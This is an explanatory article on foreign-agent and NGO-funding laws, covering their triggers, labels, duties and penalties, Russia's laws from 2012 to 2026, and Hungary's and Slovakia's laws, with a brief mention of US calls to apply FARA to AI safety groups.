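# Foreign-agent and NGO-funding laws, and how they could be used against AI safety groups

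## What foreign-agent and NGO-funding laws are

Foreign-funding laws impose special duties, labels or limits on groups for receiving money from abroad. They apply mainly to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as charities, think tanks and campaign groups, but many also cover media outlets and individuals. Foreign-agent laws also give those they cover the legal status of "foreign agent" or a close equivalent. The two best-known examples are the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 and Russia's 2012 law. They work quite differently, although Russian officials have defended their law by pointing to FARA.

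Dozens of countries had some version of a foreign-agent law by October 2025, according to Pousadela (2025), writing for CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups that campaigns against such laws. Since 2024, members of the US Congress have called for using the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) against AI safety groups, non-profits that research or campaign on severe risks from advanced AI.

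### Why NGOs take foreign money, and why governments object

Much of the money began as foreign aid. Aid agencies embraced the idea of "civil society" in the 1990s, and according to *The Civil Society Flashpoint* (Carothers and Brechenmacher 2014), funding it appealed to them as an indirect way to help shape the social and political life of other countries. Recipients look abroad because domestic donors are often few, and fewer still will pay for work that annoys the government. *Access to resources* (Voule 2022), a report by the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of association, treats the right to seek money at home or abroad as part of that freedom, since an association without funds cannot do what its members founded it to do.

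Governments give three main reasons for objecting to foreign funding of NGOs: openness about NGO finances, the prevention of terrorism and money laundering, and protection against disguised foreign interference. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found these reasons in country after country and sets them out in its *Compilation on Freedom of Association* (2022). Voule reports that some governments go further and describe foreign funding as a new form of imperialism. If Carothers and Brechenmacher are right that donors hoped to influence politics, these objections are not all pretext. The timing of the laws is still suspicious, because Voule found that governments have often brought in restrictions ahead of elections or in response to large protests.

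### The four parts of a law

Every foreign-agent or NGO-funding law has a trigger that determines whom it covers, a label for those it covers, a set of duties and a set of penalties. A law can be mild in one of these parts and harsh in another.

The trigger is the set of facts that brings a group under the law. It includes a foreign link, which legislators have defined in three ways:

- A control test covers a group only if it acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. The foreign principal is the government, organisation or person abroad for whom the group is said to act. FARA uses a control test.
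- A funding test covers a group because it receives foreign money, whether or not the funder directs anything. Georgia's law of 2024 sets the threshold at 20% of a group's funding. El Salvador's law of 2025 has no minimum.
- An influence test covers anyone whom officials consider to be under foreign influence, with no need to show money or instructions. Russia has used one since 2022.

Suppose a think tank takes a grant from a foreign foundation, chooses its own topics, and publishes a report urging a change in the law. A control test does not cover it, provided the foundation neither requested nor directed the report. Under a funding test, the grant alone establishes the foreign link. Under an influence test, the think tank could return the grant and still be put on the register if an official decided that its ideas came from abroad.

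Many laws add a second condition, that the group engages in political activity. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists foreign funds and broadly defined political activity among the common elements of foreign-agent laws. Where the definition covers any attempt to shape policy or public opinion, the condition excludes very few advocacy groups, since they exist to do that.

The label is the name that the law gives a group. It may appear only in a public register, or the law may also require the group to print it on its publications and website, which is called a labelling duty. Some laws leave registration to the group, while others let officials register a group without its consent, which is called designation. A foreign-funding law need not include a label. Slovakia's government dropped the label from its bill before parliament passed it in 2025, but kept the reporting requirements.

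These laws usually require groups to register, report regularly and undergo audits. Some governments have added limits that have little to do with disclosure. India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires groups to register before they accept foreign money. Since 2020 it has also barred them from passing that money to other groups and capped administrative spending at 20% of it. El Salvador taxes every foreign grant at 30%.

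Penalties range from fines to closure and prison. An Israeli NGO that breaks the 2016 disclosure law risks a fine of up to 29,200 shekels, about $7,500. Some democracies also provide for prison terms. Under Australia's scheme, which applies to people who lobby or communicate for foreign governments and political organisations, the penalty for failing to register is two to five years in prison.

### From accusation to official status

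Politicians accuse their critics of serving foreign paymasters whether or not a foreign-agent law exists. Kostadin Kostadinov, who leads the Bulgarian nationalist party Vazrazhdane, did so in parliament while presenting the party's sixth attempt at a foreign-agents bill. According to the OFFNews article *Парламентът не стигна до гласуване на закона за чуждестранните агенти*, he named media outlets and polling agencies that in his view serve foreign intelligence services, and said that anyone who voted against the bill was in practice acting as a foreign agent. The sitting ended without a vote on the bill.

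Kostadinov's bill would make it pointless for listeners to ask him for proof or for the outlets to deny the charge. It covers people and organisations that carry out certain public activities and receive €1,000 or more a year from abroad, directly or indirectly, with exceptions for EU money and for several fields such as health and sport. A bank statement would be enough to put a newspaper on the register, and it would then have to print "foreign agent" on its articles.

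These laws thus turn an accusation about loyalty into an official record about income. Opponents of a group can cite the register instead of proving their case, and a group that rejects the label breaks the law by omitting it. The status also brings audits and lost opportunities; Kostadinov's bill, for example, would allow bans on work in schools and universities. It is less clear what the public would learn. According to 24 Chasa's *Без регистър на чуждите агенти, депутатите само го обсъждаха*, the opposition deputy Alexander Simidchiev told parliament that Bulgarian public-benefit organisations already publish their donations and details of their donors, and that the bill would add a label but no new figures.

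Such a law could harm the groups it covers in four ways. One is stigma. People who see the label may trust the group less, and officials may stop meeting it. The Venice Commission expected officials to stop meeting labelled groups in Russia, where "foreign agent" has long suggested a spy or a traitor. Experiments can test whether a more neutral label does similar damage.

Complying with reporting and audit requirements takes staff time and money, which burdens small organisations most. When Romania proposed that associations publish their donors in the official gazette, the Venice Commission noted that publication cost 122 lei (about €20) per page, so a group with many small donors would pay more than a group with one large donor.

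A vague law can do harm before anyone enforces it, because a group that cannot tell which conduct the law covers may give up lawful work to be safe. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Voule cites a 2020 Guatemalan decree under which associations can lose their registration for using foreign funds on activities that "alter public order", a phrase the decree does not define.

The last route is loss of funds. A government can block or tax a grant, or donors can leave on their own, as the Open Society Foundations did when they closed their grant-making office in Kyrgyzstan after the country passed its law in 2024.

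Each of these routes should produce different evidence. Stigma should show up in surveys and donations, and compliance costs should show up in closures among small groups. Vague wording should lead even organisations that no authority has approached to censor themselves. A loss of funds should be visible in aid figures.

### The case for disclosure

A voter who reads a think tank's report on tariffs has good reason to ask whether an exporting country's government paid for it. The report may still be correct, but the funding may have influenced what it left out. The Venice Commission, a persistent critic of foreign-agent laws, accepts much of this reasoning. In a 2013 opinion on Egypt, it said that requiring "the utmost transparency" about foreign funding was justified. In 2017 it told Hungary that a state may monitor who an NGO's main sponsors are and could legitimately publish their names.

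Some of these laws responded to real covert influence by foreign states. FARA followed congressional investigations that uncovered German-funded propaganda meant to keep the United States neutral. Australia legislated in 2018 after intelligence reports of Chinese influence operations, including millions in political donations, and Canada did so in 2024 after documented Chinese interference in its elections. These accounts come from Pousadela, who is otherwise critical of such laws, which makes the accounts more credible. France passed its own act in 2024. Democracies therefore keep such registers too, and some want stronger ones. In June 2026 a US Senate committee advanced a bipartisan bill on foreign lobbying, whose supporters argued that China, Russia and Iran had exploited loopholes in existing law (IANS, *US Senate advances bill to counter foreign influence, hidden lobbying*, 2026).

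Another argument for testing for foreign funding instead of foreign control is that investigators can prove a bank transfer but will seldom be able to prove control. A state that wants to secretly influence another country's politics has no reason to put instructions in writing, and it may not need to give any if it picks grantees who already agree with it. On this view, a control test catches lobbyists who openly declare their clients but misses those who hide them.

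### The case against

A group can take foreign money without being under foreign control. A foundation may fund a group because it likes what the group was already doing, and the group may have five other funders who want different things. The Venice Commission concluded in 2014 that receiving foreign funding cannot by itself justify calling an organisation a foreign agent. The practical argument for basing a rule on funding is that transfers are easy to prove, but a transfer is weak evidence of control, and such a rule will cover many groups that no foreign funder directs.

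Domestic donors rarely face an equal duty, although readers have just as much reason to know the motives of a local billionaire or trade association that funds a campaign. A definition that looks neutral can also affect mainly one side of a debate. Israel's law covers NGOs that get more than half their money from foreign governments and leaves out private donations. Pousadela writes that 25 of the 27 groups it initially affected were human rights groups critical of policy towards Palestinians. Right-wing groups largely escaped because they relied mostly on private donors, many of them American.

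Another objection is that these laws restrict associations more than their aims justify. European human rights law allows such a restriction only if it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires, a test known as proportionality. The Venice Commission holds that transparency is only a possible means to a legitimate aim, not an aim in itself, and that governments need evidence of a real danger, not general suspicion of NGOs. It also distinguishes reporting to the authorities, which may help the police trace laundered money, from publishing donors' names, which adds nothing to that work. In 2019 the commission concluded that compulsory public disclosure of donors is justified only for political parties and for bodies formally engaged in paid lobbying. That is narrower than what it had told Hungary two years earlier, so the commission, though a leading critic of these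 laws, has not settled how much the public is entitled to know.

A control test answers the first objection but does not make a law safe. Georgia passed a second law in 2025 that largely copies the structure of FARA. The Venice Commission still recommended repealing or substantially revising it because of its vague terms and disproportionate sanctions, according to Tsekov's *Freedom Cannot Be Revoked*, an opinion piece against the Bulgarian bill.

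Much of both cases can be true at once. Whether a given law is a transparency measure or an attack on advocacy then depends on particulars that one can check:

- Must the authorities show that a foreign principal directed the group, or only that money arrived?
- Does the law produce information that officials or the public did not already have?
- Do groups with domestic donors, and businesses that lobby, carry the same duties? If not, what reason did the government give?
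- Does a neutral description appear once in a register, or must the group repeat a pejorative one on everything it publishes?
- Who can suspend or close a group, an official or a court?
- Do the authorities enforce the law against their allies as well as their critics?

### Timeline, 1938 to 2026

Pousadela dates the main steps up to 2025 as follows:

- 1938: The US Congress passes FARA. In 1966 it narrows the act and requires proof of action for a foreign principal.
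- 2009: Ethiopia bars NGOs that get over 10% of their funds from abroad from human rights work and advocacy. It repeals the law in 2019.
- 2012: Russia adopts its foreign-agent law after mass protests.
- 2014: Ukraine passes a package with similar provisions in January and repeals it the same month.
- 2016–2018: Israel, Hungary and Australia legislate. The EU's Court of Justice strikes down the Hungarian law in 2020.
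- 2020: Nicaragua passes a foreign-agent law, and India tightens its funding act.
- 2022: Russia drops the need for foreign money. The European Court of Human Rights rules against the 2012 law.
- 2024: Kyrgyzstan and Georgia pass foreign-agent laws. France and Canada legislate for registers of work done on behalf of foreign states.
- 2025: El Salvador passes its law. Bosnia and Herzegovina's Constitutional Court suspends one that Republika Srpska, the country's Serb entity, had adopted in February.

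In May 2026 Uganda enacted a Protection of Sovereignty Act. Before it passed, the Human Rights Defenders blog's *Uganda to follow bad example with foreign agent law?* (2026) described the bill as making it a crime to promote "the interests of a foreigner against the interests of Uganda". India's government proposed further amendments to its funding act, and Kuruvilla's *FCRA Bill 2026* (2026) reports that critics fear the state could take over and sell assets that NGOs had bought only partly with foreign money. Azerbaijan's parliament voted on 18 November to let officials suspend NGOs for up to a year without going to court. The next day a Baku court sentenced Bashir Suleymanli, who directs the Institute for Citizens' Rights, to seven and a half years in prison. According to Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Further Tightens Grip on Civil Society* (2026), his prosecution was part of a reopened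 investigation into foreign-funded NGO work.

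## Legal texts: Russia's foreign-agent law from 2012 to today

Russia's parliament passed Law 121-FZ in July 2012, after months of protest over a disputed parliamentary election and Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. The law created the status of "foreign agent" for non-commercial organisations, a category that includes most charities, foundations and campaign groups. Parliament widened the law repeatedly over the next decade, then replaced it with Law 255-FZ of 2022, which lets officials give the same status to almost anyone.

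### The law of 2012

Under Law 121-FZ, a Russian organisation became a foreign agent if it received money or other property from abroad and took part in political activity in Russia. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Federal Law N. 121-FZ on Non-Commercial Organisations* (2014) explains that the funding test had no minimum amount and covered money from foreign states, organisations and citizens, as well as money from a Russian company or charity that had itself received foreign funds.

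Political activity meant organising or paying for actions intended to influence state decisions or public opinion, according to the Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Russia's Foreign Agent law* (2014). The law exempted religious associations, state companies, employers' associations and chambers of commerce. An environmental group with a small foreign grant therefore had to register to lobby ministers, while a chamber of commerce with foreign members did not.

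The definition covered groups that pursued only their own aims as well as those acting for a foreign principal. In the Venice Commission's translation, an organisation had to take part in politics "including in the interests of foreign sources", and the word "including" makes those interests only one possibility. The Wilson Center's *Russian “Foreign Agents” Scenario*, a 2024 analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that no version of the law has required the Justice Ministry to prove that a group acted for anybody abroad.

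An organisation that met the conditions had to apply for registration on its own initiative. It then had to print the label on everything it published, report every quarter on its spending and every six months on its activities and governing bodies, and undergo an annual audit. If it failed to register, the authorities could suspend it for up to six months without going to court, and its leaders risked prosecution. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee put the maximum sentence at four years in prison, but the criminal article that the Venice Commission summarised sets it at two years, and later accounts also give two.

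The law contained no procedure for leaving the register. A group that gave up its foreign grants could not tell whether it would lose its foreign-agent status or would have to dissolve and start again.

Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the law in April 2014 and objected only to the high minimum fines. It rejected the complaint about the label, reasoning that the term "foreign agent" had lost its Soviet-era associations. The Venice Commission replied that a court could not determine through legal reasoning how people understand a word, and cited a 2012 poll in which most Russians saw the term as negative.

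### From organisations to individuals, 2014 to 2021

Only a few groups registered voluntarily, so in 2014 parliament let the Justice Ministry designate groups without their consent. The criteria for being a foreign agent and the duties that came with the label stayed the same. But the state no longer had to punish a group for refusing to call itself a foreign agent. An official could apply the label, and the group could go to court only afterwards.

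The 2016 amendment made more groups subject to the law by broadening its definition of political activity. Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Legislative Minefield* (2024) reports that the new definition covered any attempt to influence public policy, whatever the group's own purpose, including public debates, opinion polls, legal analysis, election monitoring and petitions to officials. Parliament exempted science, culture, health care, the environment and charity, but the exemption gave little protection. Officials still counted HIV prevention programmes, a submission to a United Nations human rights body and the work of a group that helped people with diabetes as political.

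Parliament then extended the law to media outlets and individuals. In 2017 it created a category of "foreign agent" media, after the United States required the Russian state broadcaster RT to register under FARA. The amendment was worded so loosely that it treated any foreign entity that distributed material and received foreign funds as a media outlet, whether or not it did any journalism. A 2019 amendment applied the category to individuals, including Russian citizens. The ministry did not enforce that part until December 2020, when it listed five people in one day, including a veteran human rights campaigner and three journalists.

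Law 481-FZ, also of December 2020, extended the rules to informal associations with no legal personality. The 2012 law had not covered these, and some activists had dissolved their NGOs and carried on in this form. The new law applied even to associations that only intended to take foreign money. It also covered individuals who published nothing. For individuals, the foreign link no longer had to be financial, since "organisational and methodological" support, which could mean attending a training course, was enough. People could also be designated for gathering military information that could be used against Russia. The Federal Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency, later listed 60 kinds of such information, all unclassified, including the state of morale in the army.

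The same law widened what counted as foreign funding. Officials could now treat people as foreign-funded if they were paid or supported by any Russian who had received money from abroad, for any reason. The political analyst Yekaterina Shulman said that officials had counted her salary from the radio station Echo of Moscow as indirect foreign funding, although the station's majority owner was a media company belonging to Gazprom, the state gas company.

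With no minimum, trivial sums were enough. Human Rights Watch gives these examples:

- In October 2020 the ministry designated a voter education group over a donation of 230 roubles, about $3, supposedly from a Moldovan citizen. The director said that the group had no means of checking its donors' nationality.
- In August 2021 it listed Golos, an election monitoring association, over about 200 roubles from an Armenian citizen.
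- The journalist Maria Borzunova said in 2022 that her designation rested on small transfers from two foreign friends who were paying her back for food and drinks.

If a funding test has no minimum amount, an opponent can bring a group under the law by sending it a few dollars. This may already have happened in 2019, when the ministry listed Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation as a foreign agent over donations from abroad. Journalists who looked into the payments concluded that they amounted to entrapment.

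The duties and penalties grew at the same time. Media outlets had to add the label whenever they mentioned a foreign agent. Law 75-FZ of April 2021 required designated groups to submit their programmes to the ministry in advance and let the ministry forbid any of them on unspecified grounds. A group that went ahead with a forbidden programme could be dissolved. For individuals, repeated failure to report or to use the label became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Agence Europe's *Russian legislation on “foreign agents” violates basic rights* reported in July 2021 that the Venice Commission had called the wording of these amendments "overly vague and broad".

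### Law 255-FZ and the influence test

By 2022 the rules were spread across several laws, with a separate register for each category. Law 255-FZ, which Putin signed on 14 July 2022 and which took effect on 1 December, merged them. It also changed what triggers foreign-agent status, which the merger did not require.

An unofficial translation of *On Control over Activities of Persons Under Foreign Influence* (2022), published by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), gives the law's text as it stood in January 2024. Article 1 defines a foreign agent as a person who has received support from abroad "and/or is under foreign influence in other forms", and whose activities include one listed in Article 4. A "person" can be an individual of any nationality, a legal entity or an informal association. Under Article 2, support includes money; organisational, methodological and scientific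 help; and "other forms of support". The article also defines influence as something a foreign source can exert "by coercion, persuasion and/or other means".

Article 4 keeps political activity as one ground. This means any activity in a long list of fields, from foreign policy to "socio-economic and national development", that is meant to influence state policy. It includes spreading "opinions on decisions taken by public authorities and their policies". A person who does none of this can still meet the definition of a foreign agent, because Article 4 also lists "dissemination of messages and materials intended for an unlimited number of persons". A public social media post on any subject fits those words.

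The definition of a foreign source extends the test further. Article 3 covers foreign states, organisations and citizens. It also covers Russians who receive money from them, and anyone under the influence of a source already on the list. If a German magazine pays a Russian writer for an article, the writer becomes a foreign source. A friend whom the writer persuades of something becomes one too. If the friend then persuades a third Russian, that person is under foreign influence, even if he has never met a foreigner or received money from one.

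The Wilson Center's analysis calls the result "an agent of nobody". An agent ordinarily acts on someone's behalf, but Law 255-FZ removed even the reference to a foreign source's interests that the 2012 law had contained. It requires no instruction, payment or link between the influence and the person's later actions. The definition would cover someone who heard an argument on a foreign broadcast, found it convincing and repeated it in public. As Human Rights Watch points out, the duty to register oneself makes little sense under such a test, since people who have been persuaded of something do not usually regard themselves as under influence, yet they face penalties for failing to declare it.

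The best reason for an influence test is that covert influence may leave no instructions or bank transfers, but judging by the justice ministry's own figures, the test seems mostly to catch something else. Meduza, a Russian news site that publishes from exile, quotes the deputy justice minister Oleg Sviridenko as saying that in 2025 the authorities found foreign funding for only 4% of the people and organisations declared foreign agents. The other 96% would not have met the funding test of 2012. Some of them may have been under other kinds of covert influence, but the ministry's published reasons seldom indicate this. When it listed the news channel Byuro in November 2026, it said that the channel had helped to make foreign agents' material, dealt with people on the register, spread false information about government decisions and opposed the war in Ukraine. The state broadcaster Vesti also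 reported that the channel's managers work outside Russia, but did not mention a foreign funder or government.

### From disclosure to exclusion

Article 11 of Law 255-FZ goes beyond informing the public and restricts what foreign agents may do. They may not hold public office, sit on official expert or advisory bodies, organise public events, donate to parties or candidates, teach minors or produce material for them, or receive state funding. They may not carry out the independent reviews through which Russian NGOs used to check draft laws for corruption risks. They also lose access to the simplified tax regime for small organisations. Together, these restrictions deny an advocacy group most of the official ways of influencing policy.

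Foreign agents must also state their status when they write to a public body or a school in connection with activities the law covers, and must tell their staff and beneficiaries about it. A separate register lists people "affiliated" with foreign agents, such as employees and board members. The ministry has not published this register, which held about 861 names at the end of 2022, more than the main register did then.

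Law 358-FZ of July 2023 barred third parties, from employers to public bodies, from helping foreign agents break the rules, and exposed them to inspections and fines if they did. A law of March 2024 banned advertising on foreign agents' channels and websites. Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin expected foreign agents to lose up to 80% of their advertising revenue as a result. The Wilson Center reports that some companies went further than the law required and refused all contracts with foreign agents.

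From 2021 the foreign-agent label appeared on ballot papers and campaign material, and a single "affiliated" candidate put it on a party's whole list. In May 2024 the Duma barred foreign agents from standing for office.

In April 2025, parliament again restricted teaching by foreign agents. A law signed that month bars them from any educational or awareness-raising activity from 1 September 2025, whatever the age of the audience, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Expanding Criteria for ‘Foreign Agent’ Designations* (2025). Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that restrictions introduced in 2025 also banned foreign agents from receiving income from intellectual work and investments. Writers and musicians who had gone abroad had often continued to live on such income.

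### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The other law that Putin signed in April 2025 widened the grounds for designation again. It allows the ministry to designate people connected with foreign government agencies or with international organisations that Russia does not belong to, and people who try to involve others in collecting military information.

Changes to the penalties have probably had more effect. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) describes them in *Foreign agents*. Since June 2025 courts have been able to try foreign agents in absentia for administrative offences committed abroad. Since October 2025 prosecutors have been able to open a criminal case after one administrative offence, where they previously needed two within a year. A Moscow court can therefore fine a journalist in Berlin in absentia for leaving the label off a post, and prosecutors can bring a criminal charge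 over the next unlabelled post.

Law 215-FZ of June 2026 tightened supervision. It requires banks to give the ministry a foreign agent's account details within three days of a request. A general law against surprise inspections no longer protects foreign agents. Those who fail to get off the register must wait a year before trying again, except for individuals who are on it for the first time. Foreign agents must also report every quarter even if nothing has changed. The Insider, an investigative outlet that is itself on the register, traces this last rule to the ministry's earlier practice of demanding such reports and penalising people who did not send them, although the law mentioned only changes. A legal research institute challenged the practice and lost in the Supreme Court in November 2025. Parliament then wrote it into the law.

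In July 2026 the Duma passed a law that builds on the foreign-agent rules and targets Russians abroad whom the authorities want to prosecute. According to the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg, it also applies to those who already have an administrative penalty under the foreign-agent law. A missing foreign-agent label can lead to such a penalty. The state can freeze the bank accounts of people covered by the new law, stop them from selling property and refuse them passports and other consular services. The first list, published on 23 October, had 12 names, and the ministry added ten more on 6 November, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Partidele politice anti-Kremlin „Rusia Pașnică” și „Rassvet”, numite „agenți străini”*.

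On the same day in November, the ministry designated two opposition parties, Peaceful Russia and Rassvet, as foreign agents. Law 255-FZ exempts only political parties that the state has registered, and neither of these was registered. Rassvet denied receiving any foreign money, but that is not a defence under the present law. Later that month, the Duma voted 380 to 0 to restrict foreign agents' books. The Ukrainian site UA.News reports that the bill requires the books to carry an adults-only mark and a notice of the author's status, and bans shops from displaying them with the cover facing out.

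### Undesirable organisations

Since 2015 Russia has had a second law, on the "undesirable activities" of foreign and international NGOs, which the Venice Commission reviews in its *Opinion on Federal Law No 129-FZ on amending certain Legislative Acts*. The Prosecutor General's Office can declare an NGO undesirable if it finds that the NGO threatens Russia's constitutional order, defence or security. The NGO must then close its offices and projects in Russia and may not distribute anything there, even online. An amendment of August 2024 extended the law to organisations founded by foreign state bodies.

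Foreign agents may in theory keep working under that label, but an undesirable organisation may not work in Russia at all, and people who deal with it commit an offence. According to EUAA's *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*, taking part in such an organisation's activities brings a fine of 5,000 to 15,000 roubles (about €50 to €150) the first time and up to four years in prison if repeated. Sharing a link to its articles can count as taking part. Financing the organisation carries up to five years in prison, and organising its activities up to six.

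The register of undesirable organisations had 269 entries in October 2025, including Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House. In 2024, courts issued 178 fines for involvement with such organisations, more than in the previous two years combined, and 81 of those fines concerned independent media. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the authorities opened at least 25 criminal cases, and courts convicted at least 37 people.

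The foreign-agent law burdens the Russian group that receives a grant and makes it disclose its funders. The undesirable-organisations law lets prosecutors ban a funder, after which the group must end the relationship or risk criminal charges. Since 2021 the ministry has also been able to inspect any Russian group alleged to have taken part in an undesirable organisation's event, even if the allegation isn't credible. Some organisations are on both lists. The Moscow Times, for example, first had to carry a foreign-agent label, and sharing its material later became illegal.

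Both laws affected the politician Andrei Pivovarov in 2021. Because he had run an NGO that the authorities had designated a foreign agent, his party, Yabloko, had to print the "affiliated" label on its material for that year's parliamentary election, and the label also appeared on the ballot. By the time of the election he was in custody over a social media repost that the authorities linked to an undesirable organisation. In July 2022 a court sentenced him to four years.

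### How many designations and prosecutions

The number of new foreign agents rose sharply in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the introduction of the influence test. The law had just begun to cover individuals, and a parliamentary election was due in September.

| Year | New foreign agents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | Wilson Center |
| 2021 | 113 | Wilson Center |
| 2022 | 188 | Wilson Center |
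| 2023 | 227 | Wilson Center |
| 2024 | 169 | EUAA |
| 2025 | 215 | Meduza |

By June 2026 the list had more than 1,200 people and organisations, according to Meduza. Totals vary between sources, partly because some include names that the ministry has since removed. Most new entries are now individuals. Of the 215 entries added in 2025, 178 were people, according to the Russian rights group OVD-Info. The group told the EU asylum agency that the ministry had earlier tended to designate well-known figures, but has recently designated many people because of their ties to a particular organisation. Many members of Memorial, the human rights organisation that courts ordered closed in 2021, are now individually designated as foreign agents.

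Criminal prosecution came much later than designation. Before the amendments of December 2020, Human Rights Watch knew of only one criminal case for evading a foreign agent's duties, against the head of a women's peacebuilding group in southern Russia, and investigators dropped it in 2017. By June 2024, investigators had opened cases against 25 people. By 9 December 2024, OVD-Info had counted at least 32 people facing such charges, and 29 of the cases had been opened that year.

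Much higher figures also circulate, but they include charges under other laws. The EU agency cites 150 politically motivated criminal cases against foreign agents in 2024, including cases for spreading "false information" about the army. A human rights defender it interviewed in October 2025 estimated that 25 to 30% of foreign agents faced criminal charges of some kind. This is one person's estimate, but it is plausible because many people on the register had criticised the war. Fines are far more common than criminal cases. They totalled more than 230 million roubles (about $3.3 million) in 2022, and since January 2025 courts have also fined ordinary social media users for quoting a foreign agent without adding the label.

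### The official justification and the comparison with FARA

The drafters of the 2012 law said they wanted "openness and publicity" in the work of foreign-funded groups that took part in politics. The Venice Commission accepted this aim as legitimate on its face but objected to the means. Officials also described the law as a defence against interference. In December 2021, when members of his human rights council criticised the law at a meeting, Putin answered that Russian media were being treated as foreign agents abroad and that Russia had to protect its domestic affairs.

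Since 2022 officials have talked less about openness. The Justice Ministry praised Law 255-FZ for reducing foreign agents' "destructive influence". In 2023 the justice minister, Konstantin Chuichenko, proposed designating people whose activities were directed against Russia's "spiritual and moral values", a ground with no foreign element. When Volodin introduced the rules on bank data that apply from December 2026, he said they were directed at those who had "betrayed the country", the Russian news service NSN reported. These are reasons to punish someone, and they would apply equally to a critic with no connection to another country.

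Russian officials told the Venice Commission's delegation in 2013 that they had modelled the law on FARA, and the law's supporters have repeated this ever since. The two laws share a name for the people they cover, a public register and a labelling duty, but their triggers differ. FARA uses a control test, and the Venice Commission noted in 2014 that American NGOs may take foreign money without registering. Law 121-FZ used a funding test, and Law 255-FZ requires neither money nor instructions. The claim was therefore wrong about the trigger from the start, and each major change to the Russian trigger has moved it further from the American one.

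The comparison with FARA is stronger on other points. The Wilson Center's analysis rejects the charge of double standards but acknowledges that researchers have found stigmatising terms and broad wording in both laws. Russia's 2017 media amendment was also a direct response to an American use of FARA. But the United States had applied FARA to a broadcaster that the Russian state owns and funds, while Russia's amendment covered any foreign outlet with foreign income, including those that no government controls.

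## Legal texts: Hungary's 2017 law and other designs compared

Hungary's 2017 foreign-funding law seems mild compared with Russia's. It did not bar NGOs from any field of work, take their money or use the term "foreign agent". Other governments have gone further by taxing foreign grants, capping them or requiring a permit for them. Several democracies have instead set up registers that cover only work done for a foreign state.

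### Hungary's Act LXXVI of 2017

*Act LXXVI of 2017* (Hungary's National Assembly, 2017), which parliament passed on 13 June 2017, applied to an association or foundation once its support from abroad reached a yearly threshold. The purpose of the money didn't matter, so a dog shelter that reached the threshold had the same duties as a group that sued the government.

The Act sets the threshold at twice an amount in Hungary's money-laundering law, without stating the figure. *What Is The Problem With The Hungarian Law On Foreign Funded NGOs?*, by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, a rights group that opposed the Act, puts the threshold at HUF 7.2 million a year. That was about €24,000, according to Agence Europe's *Hungarian law on civil society organisations receiving funding from abroad*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2020) gives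 7.2 million as the amount before doubling, which would make the threshold 14.4 million. The court probably quoted the doubled figure by mistake, since the other two sources agree on 7.2 million.

The Act exempted sports associations, religious organisations and the organisations of national minorities. It also exempted bodies that Hungarian law does not class as NGOs, such as political parties and trade unions. It did not apply to businesses, even those that lobby. EU grants that reached an NGO through a Hungarian state body did not count as foreign funding, but grants received directly from the EU did.

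An organisation that reached the threshold had 15 days to notify its regional court, which then registered it as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad". Each year it had to report its foreign income to the court. The report listed every payment from donors who gave HUF 500,000 (about €1,500) or more, with the donor's name and, for individuals, their country and city. For smaller donors, it gave only their number and combined total. A Hungarian living in Vienna who gave €150 a month, or €1,800 a year, would have been named.

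The ministry in charge of the state's NGO website published a list of registered organisations. The clause on this list mentions only their names, addresses and tax numbers, but the Court of Justice describes the donors' details as public too. Each organisation also had to state its status on its homepage and in all its publications while it was on the register.

Penalties came in stages. A prosecutor who learned of a breach had to give the organisation 30 days to comply, then another 15. If it still did not comply, the prosecutor asked the court to fine it between HUF 10,000 and 900,000 (about €30 to €2,700). If the organisation continued to refuse, the court could appoint an administrator for up to 90 days or dissolve it. Prosecutors had to act proportionately, and no official could close an NGO without a court order. The court also had to delete an organisation's entry if its foreign income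 fell below the threshold the next year, a provision that Russia's 2012 law lacked.

In the preamble, the government argues that the public has an interest in NGOs' finances because NGOs help to form public opinion. It warns that unknown foreign donors might use NGOs to promote their own interests instead of the community's, which could threaten Hungary's political and economic interests. It adds that the Act would help fight money laundering. Gergely Gulyás, a deputy leader of the governing Fidesz party's parliamentary group, noted that the Venice Commission had accepted access to information on foreign funding as a legitimate objective. According to Daily News Hungary's *Fidesz accepts Venice Commission recommendations concerning civil organisations law*, he also defended the bill by referring to George Soros, the American billionaire and philanthropist.

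The commission qualified its acceptance with a warning, quoted in The Orange Files' *The NGO Law*, that a "virulent campaign" by state authorities against foreign-funded groups could change its view of rules that looked acceptable on paper. The Court of Justice ruled against the Act in June 2020, and Hungary later replaced it.

### Slovakia's law without a foreign element

In 2024, Slovakia's governing coalition first proposed a label much like Hungary's, "organisation with foreign support", for NGOs that received more than €5,000 from abroad. It then considered calling NGOs "lobbyists" if they seemed to influence politicians, and letting the interior ministry dissolve them for administrative errors. The Council of Europe's *Expert Council on NGO Law publishes addendum to its opinion* reports that the coalition dropped both ideas before the final vote on 16 April 2025.

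The law that passed treated foreign and domestic money alike, so it was no longer strictly a foreign-funding law. NGOs with an annual income above €35,000 had to file a public statement of their funding and identify donors who gave more than €5,000 in a year. Those that failed to do so faced fines and possible dissolution, according to International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Another clause combined the incomes of NGOs that shared a director. As SITA's *Ústavný súd dal ombudsmanovi Dobrovodskému za pravdu* explains, this could bring in small associations well below the threshold on their own.

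The Slovak law treated foreign and domestic donors equally, which removed the objection that such laws single out foreign donors, but the Constitutional Court still found it unconstitutional on 17 December 2025. According to the ombudsman's account in 24hod.sk's *Dobrovodský pripomenul dôležitý termín, sporná novela zákona o mimovládkach čoskoro stratí platnosť* (2026), the judges reasoned that transparency is a means of controlling the state, whereas NGOs and their donors are private persons who manage private property. The law's duties stopped applying when the ruling appeared in the official gazette on 4 February 2026. Parliament did not amend the law within six months, and it expired on 4 August.

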